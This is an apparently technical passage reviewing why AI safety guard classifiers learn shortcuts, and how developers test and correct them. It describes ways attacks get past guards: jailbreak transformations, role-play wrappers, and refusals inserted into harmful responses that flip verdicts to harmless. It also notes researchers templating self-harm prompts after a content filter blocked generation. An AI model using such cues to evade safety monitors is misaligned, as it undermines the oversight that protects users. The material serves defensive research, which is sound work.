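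The developers' own figures contradict their explanation that the false alarms come from a shortage of harmful training examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. The groups with far fewer false alarms have even smaller shares of harmful examples, and such a shortage should make a guard flag fewer prompts, not more. The choice of translation model does not explain the difference either, since the same model translated the Indic languages, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Developers could at least test whether the language itself triggers the false alarms by taking harmless English prompts that the guard passes, translating them into Hindi and Thai, and having native speakers check the translations.

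The proportions of harmful prompts also show that language still predicts the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts within each language as roughly one to one, but only 25% to 36% of the prompts in each translated group are harmful, compared with 45% of the English ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard's developers borrowed Anthropic's idea of generating data from a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guards against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model without safety training wrote queries and responses for each category in the policy. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these texts, varied the system prompt, applied jailbreak techniques, and combined several of these changes. They augmented both harmful and harmless examples, which is necessary to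 keep a transformation from becoming a cue itself.

The chemical weapons policy uses several of the same phrases in its harmful and harmless sections, so those phrases alone do not predict the label. The harmful section covers scaling up production, accessing laboratories and developing release systems for a weapon. The harmless section includes scaling up agricultural production, accessing a college laboratory and developing release systems for a computer program. The policy also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, among the texts this guard should pass, so a guard trained on such examples cannot rely on a generally criminal tone.

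Sharma and colleagues filtered refusals out of the generated data, because even a model without safety training sometimes refuses. A refusal left in the harmful class would teach the guard a wrong label. Filtering removes these mislabeled examples, but it does not add harmful responses that contain refusal wording, which WildGuard's training data lacked.

The researchers tested the trained guards on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from training. The model refused more than 95% of these attempts with the guards and 14% without them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

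They also varied the number of transformations in training, using a quarter of the usual data. At a fixed false positive rate, guards trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. This is the closest these studies come to an ablation of augmentation, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. More transformations may have weakened the link between surface form and label, or they may only have made more attacks resemble the training data. Testing harmless requests with the same unusual transformations would help distinguish these explanations, because a guard that flags anything in a strange format would catch the attacks but also flag the harmless requests.

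The output guards did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, which suggests that such a cue may be at work. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar attacks made the main model write worse answers, which the guard was more likely to flag. If so, the guard's success depends partly on the attacker getting poor answers.

In the later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the 2025 recipe for synthetic data, so their work does not answer these questions about the data. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but that result does not show how much the data contributed.

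Sharma and colleagues also advise that data from automated red-teaming should not include harmless queries too close to the boundary with harmful ones, because such queries make the labels noisy. HaloGuard's pairs are deliberately close to that boundary. Its developers tried to limit the noise by having a language model check each prompt and rewrite any that drifted into practical instructions for harm. No study has compared the two approaches, and Sharma and colleagues say they did not test all their advice in controlled experiments.

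### Baszta's Polish commands

A developer can also match the style of the training data to the texts that the guard will classify. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did this for a Polish guard with 124 million parameters and five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Most of their training texts were statements, but their main test set, Gadzi Język, consists of commands to a language model, such as "Devise a strategy" or "Write how", so they generated 812 harmful commands in the same form. GPT-5 wrote most of them. A content filter blocked about 90% of the requests for self-harm prompts, so the researchers assembled those from templates.

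Without any synthetic training data, macro F1 on Gadzi Język (here the average over the five categories) fell from 0.633 to 0.472. The paper also reports that adding the crime prompts raised F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. The score of 0.985 means little because 505 of the 520 test prompts count as crime, so a guard that labels every text as crime gets the same score. An earlier version of Baszta without the new crime prompts had also already reached 0.985.

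With thresholds fitted to this test set, the final guard flagged every harmless text as crime. Górski and colleagues refitted the thresholds on balanced data, which lowered the false positive rate on harmless text to 5.5% but also lowered macro F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.700 to 0.496.

The added data seems to have done more to fit the guard to the test than to remove a shortcut. The guard had originally been trained on few commands and may not have learned how to classify them. Afterwards it had been trained on hundreds, all harmful, and the researchers describe no harmless ones. The guard could therefore have come to rely more on command form as a cue for harm. Gadzi Język has no harmless prompts, so testing on it cannot show whether this happened.

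Baszta's results on the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, which does have harmless prompts, are mixed. Wrapping harmful requests in role-play or fiction lowered its F1 only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.551, while the F1 of Sójka, another Polish guard, fell from 0.512 to 0.425. But Baszta also flagged 35.7% of the harmless prompts. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a guard of the same size, flagged only 7.0% of them and caught 99.2% of the prompts in Gadzi Język. The comparison somewhat favours HerBERT-PL-Guard, because the benchmark's labels follow the categories it was trained on.

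Training on commands makes sense because real users give them, but the data also needs an equal number of harmless commands in the same style, such as "Write how to bake bread". Retraining the guard with those included, then testing it on new harmful and harmless commands, would show whether it had learned more than the command form.

### Generated text in one class only

Developers usually generate data because they have too few harmful examples, and they often keep the harmless ones they already have. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (May 2026) tested a similar setup in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They trained detectors for four faults in a model's responses: unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In each training set, they replaced the faulty responses with generated ones and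 kept the original good responses.

They compared prompting a model for faulty responses with producing them by activation steering. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it writes, which pushes the text towards a chosen property. A larger multiplier on those numbers pushes harder. The table shows the detectors' AUC on the original test data.

| Fault | Original data | Prompted responses | Best steered responses |
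|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |

Replacing only the faulty half of the responses with generated text lowered AUC every time, in one case by 21 points. The detectors may have learned to recognise generated text, since its style now predicted the label. Poor examples could also explain the drops, because a response generated to be sycophantic may not be very sycophantic. Replacing the good responses too, using the same generator, would separate the two explanations. Of the faults tested, only toxicity is a typical target for a guard, so the size of the drops may differ for guard models.

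Steering beat prompting for three of the four faults, but the table shows the best of many settings, chosen by their test scores. Of the 136 steered training sets, 41 produced a better detector than prompting did. Most of the 41 were for unfaithfulness, and none were for toxicity.

Deshpande and colleagues attribute part of the variation to diversity. They measured diversity by how much a compression program could shrink a set of responses, since repetitive text compresses well. Stronger steering made the responses more alike in seven of eight combinations of model and fault. It also mostly shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model and lengthened those of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both changes can create cues, because the unsteered half of the data keeps its original variety and lengths.

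The evidence that diversity improves the detectors is weaker. The researchers combined steering success and coherence into one score and correlated it with AUC over 28 detectors for each fault. The correlation was 0.38 for sycophancy and −0.05 for unfaithfulness. Adding diversity to the score gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 for sycophancy and 0.10 to 0.27 for unfaithfulness, depending on how diversity was measured. With 28 detectors, a correlation below about 0.37 could easily be chance. For another 24 detectors, trained on text from steering a single layer, the score with diversity had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65 with AUC, but the researchers don't report the correlation without diversity.

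The researchers replaced the original examples instead of adding to them because, when they kept the originals, adding even poor generated data left the detector about as good as before. Keeping real harmful examples, even just a few, therefore seems to prevent some of the damage from poor generated data.

### Order of work

These studies suggest the following order for a rebuild:

1. Write down the policy and set aside test data from other pipelines. Take no style examples from those datasets, not even from their training parts.
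2. Count the known cues in each class, including length by band and common combinations of cues.
3. Collect real texts for both classes from the same sources as far as possible.
4. Generate what is missing for both classes with the same model, style examples and requested lengths. Give each harmful topic harmless counterparts from several angles.
5. Apply every translation, paraphrase, template and encoding to both classes at the same rate. Filter afterwards, and then count again, because filters can remove more from one class than from the other.
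6. Put all versions of one idea into the same split.
7. Train the guard and choose its threshold on data with plenty of harmless text.

Several checks need repeating after every rebuild, since each change to the data can create a new cue:

- Repeat the cue counts and the word count on the final dataset, and look closely at any words that have newly become predictive. A naive Bayes classifier should find the labels harder to predict than before, though not impossible, because some words are real evidence.
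- Search the training data for copies of the test texts. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 texts of PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, in their own training data with a simple exact match. Close paraphrases and translations need a looser search.
- Measure the share of held-out pairs in which the guard gets both halves right. Some of these pairs should come from people or from another generator, because the harmless sentences that Li and Liu added for InjecGuard helped most on tests written in the same way.
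- Compare the old and new guards on the same texts, with recall and the false positive rate for each language, length band and type of request. When HaloGuard's developers first added translations without limits, harmless translated prompts came to dominate the data, and the guard began to miss more harmful prompts in English.

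## Correct the classifier without rebuilding the data

A developer can't always rebuild a guard's training data, because the data may belong to another company or collecting more may take too long. Other remedies keep the texts as they are and change the training procedure, the guard's internal representation or its final score.

### Seven attempts to remove the mark of the dataset

Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results. The gap was 8.4 points of AUC for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

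Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, using the network's internal representation. Training adjusts the representation so that the harm classifier performs well and the dataset classifier performs badly. If this works perfectly, the representation contains no information about the source dataset.

Reweighting changes how much each prompt counts in training. If a prompt's weight is one divided by the size of its dataset, all datasets have the same total influence, and one AdvBench prompt counts about 29 times as much as one BIPIA prompt. Fomin also tried a milder version that divides by the square root of the size, and another that balances attack categories. Class balancing gives harmful and harmless prompts the same total weight.

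Projection changes the activations. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, found the 16 directions in activation space that were most important for that classification, and subtracted each prompt's component along them. The harm probe then used only what remained. For the seventh remedy, the probe used features from a sparse autoencoder, and Fomin set 22 of them to zero because the probe's weights on them depended heavily on one dataset being in the training data.

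| Remedy | Language model | Change in the overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.4 |
| Weights by dataset size | Llama 3.1 8B | −1.0 |
| Weights by square root of dataset size | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.5 |
| Weights by attack category | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Projection | Llama 3.1 8B | −1.75 |
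| Zeroing 22 features | Gemma 3 27B | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap. The comparison is loose because the changes seem to be in accuracy, whereas the gap is in AUC. Even so, the main probe's accuracy on held-out datasets was only 81.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The weights didn't help because every Mosscap prompt is an attack. The opening those prompts share predicts the label perfectly whether their weight is large or small. Class balancing has the same limitation, and Fomin's standard probe already used it.

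### Why projection made things worse

Suppose a developer has only two datasets, harmless emails from Enron and attacks from LLMail. Any feature that distinguishes the attacks from the harmless emails also distinguishes LLMail from Enron, so removing every direction that identifies the dataset also removes the directions that identify attacks. Domain-adversarial training has the same problem, because a representation that contains no information about the dataset also contains none about the label.

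The conflict is less severe with Fomin's 17 datasets because six of them contain both labels. But the other 11 contain only one, so even a perfect attack detector would reveal something about a prompt's source. For example, a prompt that is clearly an attack can't have come from Enron, Dolly or three other datasets.

The results fit this explanation. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the 1.75-point loss came from the particular directions removed. Results on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. If the overall figure counts each prompt equally, LLMail's gain added 2 points, so the other datasets together must have subtracted nearly 4. Fomin considers the results consistent with an overlap between the directions for source and harm, but not proof that one depends on the other.

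The dataset classifier had 17 classes, one for each dataset, so it apparently trained on the held-out dataset too. A developer facing a new data source could not do that. The 22 features on Gemma were also chosen using all the datasets, which may slightly inflate the 0.7-point gain.

### What the seven trials leave open

Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. He found no setting for domain-adversarial training that both improved overall accuracy and stayed stable across random seeds, though he doesn't claim that none exists. The method gained 13 points on BIPIA but lost 9 on Mosscap. Each of the seven remedies was tested on only one language model, and all were tested on probes, so a fine-tuned guard might respond differently.

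Two other known methods were not among the seven. One trains on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss, and the other trains a first classifier and then gives more weight to the examples that classifier got wrong. Fomin expects little from either because both look for the shortcut within the training data, where a cue that identifies a single-label dataset causes no errors.

Changing the probe's input had larger effects than any of the seven remedies. On Gemma, accuracy under LODO was 68.3% with raw activations and 76.2% with autoencoder features. On Llama, raw activations did better, at 81.8% against 74.5%. Moving Llama's probe from the end of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. These options are quick to try for a probe, but choosing among them can overfit,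 so the developer needs another dataset for the final test.

### Subtract the score of the shuffled text

Counterfactual inference works on a finished guard. Tasawong and colleagues shuffle the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They treat the guard's score for the shuffled text as the contribution of the words alone and subtract part of it:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

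Here f is the guard's raw score before conversion to a probability, and α sets how strong the correction is. λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are among the 100 most strongly associated with a label in the training data. Tasawong and colleagues corrected separately for words associated with the harmful label and words associated with the harmless label.

In this invented example, a score above zero means "harmful", α is 1 and λ is 0.5 for every prompt.

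| Prompt | Score | Score when shuffled | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a story about a thief who creates a fake ID" | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| "Write instructions to create a fake ID" | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| "Create a friendly note that gets my aunt to share her bank PIN" | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The correction removes the false alarm on the story and keeps the correct verdict on the instructions, but it misses the attack on the aunt. Shuffling keeps "bank" and "PIN" as well as "Write" and "Create", so the subtraction removes real evidence along with the shortcut. With α at 0.2, none of the three verdicts would change.

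WildGuard's results show the same trade. The table gives averages over six test sets, in percent, for the correction of harmful-associated words.

| α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| 0.2 | 93.0 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| 0.4 | 92.2 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| 0.8 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 80.8 |
| 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |

At full strength, the correction more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed, from 6.4% to 13.7%. If these averages came from a single test set with 100 harmful prompts, the correction would prevent about 13 false alarms and cause about 7 extra misses. Correcting for harmless-associated words at α = 1 had the opposite effect, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1%. F1 dropped to 77.2.

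Raising the threshold would also trade recall for precision, without a second run of the guard on shuffled text. An operator needs to know whether the correction gives better precision than a higher threshold at the same recall, and the averages don't show this. Setting λ also requires the training data, or at least its word counts. Tasawong and colleagues consider the correction insufficient because it weakens the influence of keywords but doesn't make the guard better at recognising intent. They recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

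### Switch off the parts that respond to refusals

*When Refusal Looks Safe* takes a more targeted approach to guards that pass harmful responses when these contain a refusal. A language model consists largely of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process the information at each token. The method, sparse complementary masking, looks for the heads and neurons that produce the shortcut and switches them off:

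1. Insert refusals at the start of harmful responses in WildGuardMix, and collect 300 cases in which this turns a correct verdict into "harmless".
2. Add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses, with the guard's original outputs, as behaviour to preserve.
3. Freeze the guard's weights and give every head and neuron a switch.
4. Train the switches so that the network with the "on" parts gives the outputs to be preserved, while the network with only the "off" parts reproduces the wrong verdicts. A penalty keeps the "off" group small.
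5. Set the weights of the "off" parts to zero permanently.

GuardReasoner needs a different version of steps 1 and 2 because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. For this model, the researchers compared two refusals inserted into the same response, one that misled the guard and one that did not. The search takes a few hours on one A100 chip for any of the guards, and the edited guard runs no slower than the original.

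The table shows results on WildGuard's test set, in percent. The failure rate is the share of harmful responses for which an inserted refusal reversed a correct verdict. The false positive rates (FPR) follow from the published recall and F1 and the numbers of harmful (282) and harmless (1,406) responses.

| Guard | Failure rate, before → after | Recall, before → after | FPR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
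| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 → 2.9 | 67.4 → 72.0 | 2.1 → 3.3 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7 | 74.1 → 76.6 | 3.0 → 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4 | 64.2 → 77.3 | 5.6 → 11.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4 | 62.4 → 77.3 | 2.6 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4 | 76.6 → 73.4 | 4.8 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0 | 81.2 → 82.3 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

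The mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and mean F1 hardly changed (75.3 before, 75.0 after). But both Llama Guards flagged more than twice as many harmless responses after masking, so part of their improvement may come from a general tendency to flag more. Lowering the original guards' thresholds until their false positive rates match those after masking would show how large that part is. A general tendency to flag more can hardly explain WildGuard's result, since its failure rate fell by 35 points while its false positive rate rose by about one.

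The masks also reduced failures in settings they had not been trained on. For refusals at the end of a response, the mean failure rate fell from 12.2% to 2.8%. For refusals at the start, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a separate collection of questions and answers. The guards could still recognise real refusals, with a mean F1 of 86.6 compared with 87.1 before masking. However, all the tests after masking used the same three refusals as the search, so it is unknown whether the masks work for other wordings. One such wording, "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic", had by itself misled GuardReasoner 1B on 18.9% of the harmful responses.

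Masking can easily damage a guard. In WildGuard, masking only neurons cut the failure rate to zero but lowered F1 on unedited responses from 75.9 to 41.6. Masking only attention heads preserved F1 but left a failure rate of 16.0%. Achieving a low failure rate while preserving F1 required masking both neurons and attention heads.

### Why it helps to know the cue

The refusal experiment had pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, so the search can separate what to remove from what to keep. Fomin's trials had no such pairs. Without a known cue, Fomin had to use the source dataset as a stand-in for every possible cue, and the source also carries information about harm.

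A developer who knows the cue can also test a correction directly, by inserting the cue and checking whether the guard's verdicts change. Zeroing a feature that depends on one dataset may achieve nothing if other features carry the same information, as happened on Llama. The test would detect this because inserting the cue would still change the verdicts.

Sometimes the type of cue is known but the specific cues are not. For cues in wording, Pinneri and Louizos train a guard to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrases, so nobody has to list the words. This needs no new harm labels, because a language model writes the paraphrases and the guard is trained only to score them consistently. But the scores can be consistently wrong, and paraphrases that change the meaning, as some of Pinneri and Louizos's did, would teach the guard to ignore real differences.

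*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) has a similar scope. It trains reasoning models, rather than guards, to stop relying on trigger words and formatting when they decide whether to refuse. It leaves cues from position, response style and particular datasets to future work.

As with changes to the data, removing one shortcut can make a model depend more on others, according to research cited in the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024). After masking refusals, a developer should also repeat the tests for trigger words, length and question form.

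### Make the guard reason first

A guard that writes about the user's intent before giving a verdict might be less likely to react to surface cues. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested such guards at NVIDIA in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, explain the label of each text in WildGuardMix, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation followed by a verdict. Its average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.841, compared with 0.832 for the same model trained on labels alone.

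A guard trained for 50 passes over only 500 examples reached an F1 of 0.828, within 3% of full training. Sreedhar and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning guards resist overfitting. But four other random sets of 500 averaged 0.746, apparently after the usual five passes. Fifty passes over 500 examples is as much training as five passes over 5,000, which gave 0.840, so the number of training steps may matter more than the number of examples. The study also lacks a comparison with a guard trained on 500 labels without reasoning. Because 500 random examples from WildGuardMix contain the same cues as the full dataset, a good score on standard benchmarks doesn't show that the guard ignores them.

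The refusal tests give more direct evidence on that point. Both GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning, yet inserted refusals often misled them, and they had the highest failure rates after masking. In their training data, refusals correlate almost perfectly with the harmless label, and explanations written to justify those labels may just describe the shortcut.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning on accuracy by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data with and without the explanations. F1 was 81.35 with them and 81.42 without. When the released GuardReasoner wrote new explanations for the same inputs, a majority vote changed the verdict in only 5.1% of cases. Na concludes that the explanation mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. At a false positive rate of 1%, a text classifier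 with 395 million parameters caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, though the two differ in much more than reasoning.

The form of the reasoning may matter. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains a guard, ARBITER, to argue both that a prompt is harmless and that it is harmful, in either order, and to compare the two arguments before giving a verdict. Normally every token counts equally in the training loss, so a long explanation outweighs the one-word verdict. ARBITER's weighted loss instead averages over the explanation, the verdict and the formatting separately, then adds the results. The table shows F1 on datasets that the guard was not trained on.

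| Trained on → tested on | No reasoning, normal loss | Plain reasoning, normal loss | Plain reasoning, weighted loss | Two arguments, normal loss | Two arguments, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 → WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 → ToxicChat | 71.5 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix → Aegis 2.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 71.9 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 68.8 |
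| ToxicChat → Aegis 2.0 | 73.7 | 47.0 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 73.9 |

With the normal loss, plain reasoning made every transfer worse. The full method improved five of the six transfers. The average gain across all six was 1.5 points, most of it from one transfer. Nobody trained a guard with the weighted loss but without reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to the two arguments. Islam and colleagues later replaced the written arguments with internal activations in LR-GUARD, which beat ARBITER in four of the six transfers, so the guard doesn't seem to need to write out whatever helps it.

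More reasoning at run time has also brought only small gains. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that a guard judges, which changed some of the guard's verdicts. High reasoning effort reduced the number of changed verdicts for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, but the model still missed more harmful texts than it did without the documents.

Reasoning is easier to justify when operators write their own policies. On two benchmarks of such policies, Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guard reached an average F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.845 without reasoning. It took 171% longer per text than WildGuard. Limiting its reasoning to one sentence cut the extra time to 35%, but also lowered its average F1 on custom policies to 0.854, which removed most of the advantage.

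### Which remedy fits which finding

The choice depends mostly on how precisely the tests have identified the problem and on whether the developer can change the guard's weights.

| Finding | Remedy to try first | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AUC is high on each dataset, but accuracy is low | A new threshold, set on text like the guard's real traffic | Recall and false positive rate on each source |
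| A phrase changes verdicts when inserted into otherwise identical text | Masking of heads and neurons | New wordings of the phrase, and false alarms on unedited text |
| Verdicts change between paraphrases | Consistency training on paraphrases that people have checked | Whether edits that remove the harm still change the verdict |
| Words typical of harmful prompts cause false alarms, and retraining is impossible | Counterfactual inference with a small α | A higher threshold at the same recall |
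| A probe relies on features that depend on one dataset | Zeroing them, or reading another layer or position | Results for each held-out dataset, since averages hide large losses |
| Accuracy falls on new datasets and nobody knows the cue | More tests to find the cue, or new data; none of Fomin's seven remedies closed the gap | The same tests on a source kept out of all tuning |
| The guard fails when an operator changes the policy | Training with reasoning | The same base model trained without reasoning, and the delay per text |
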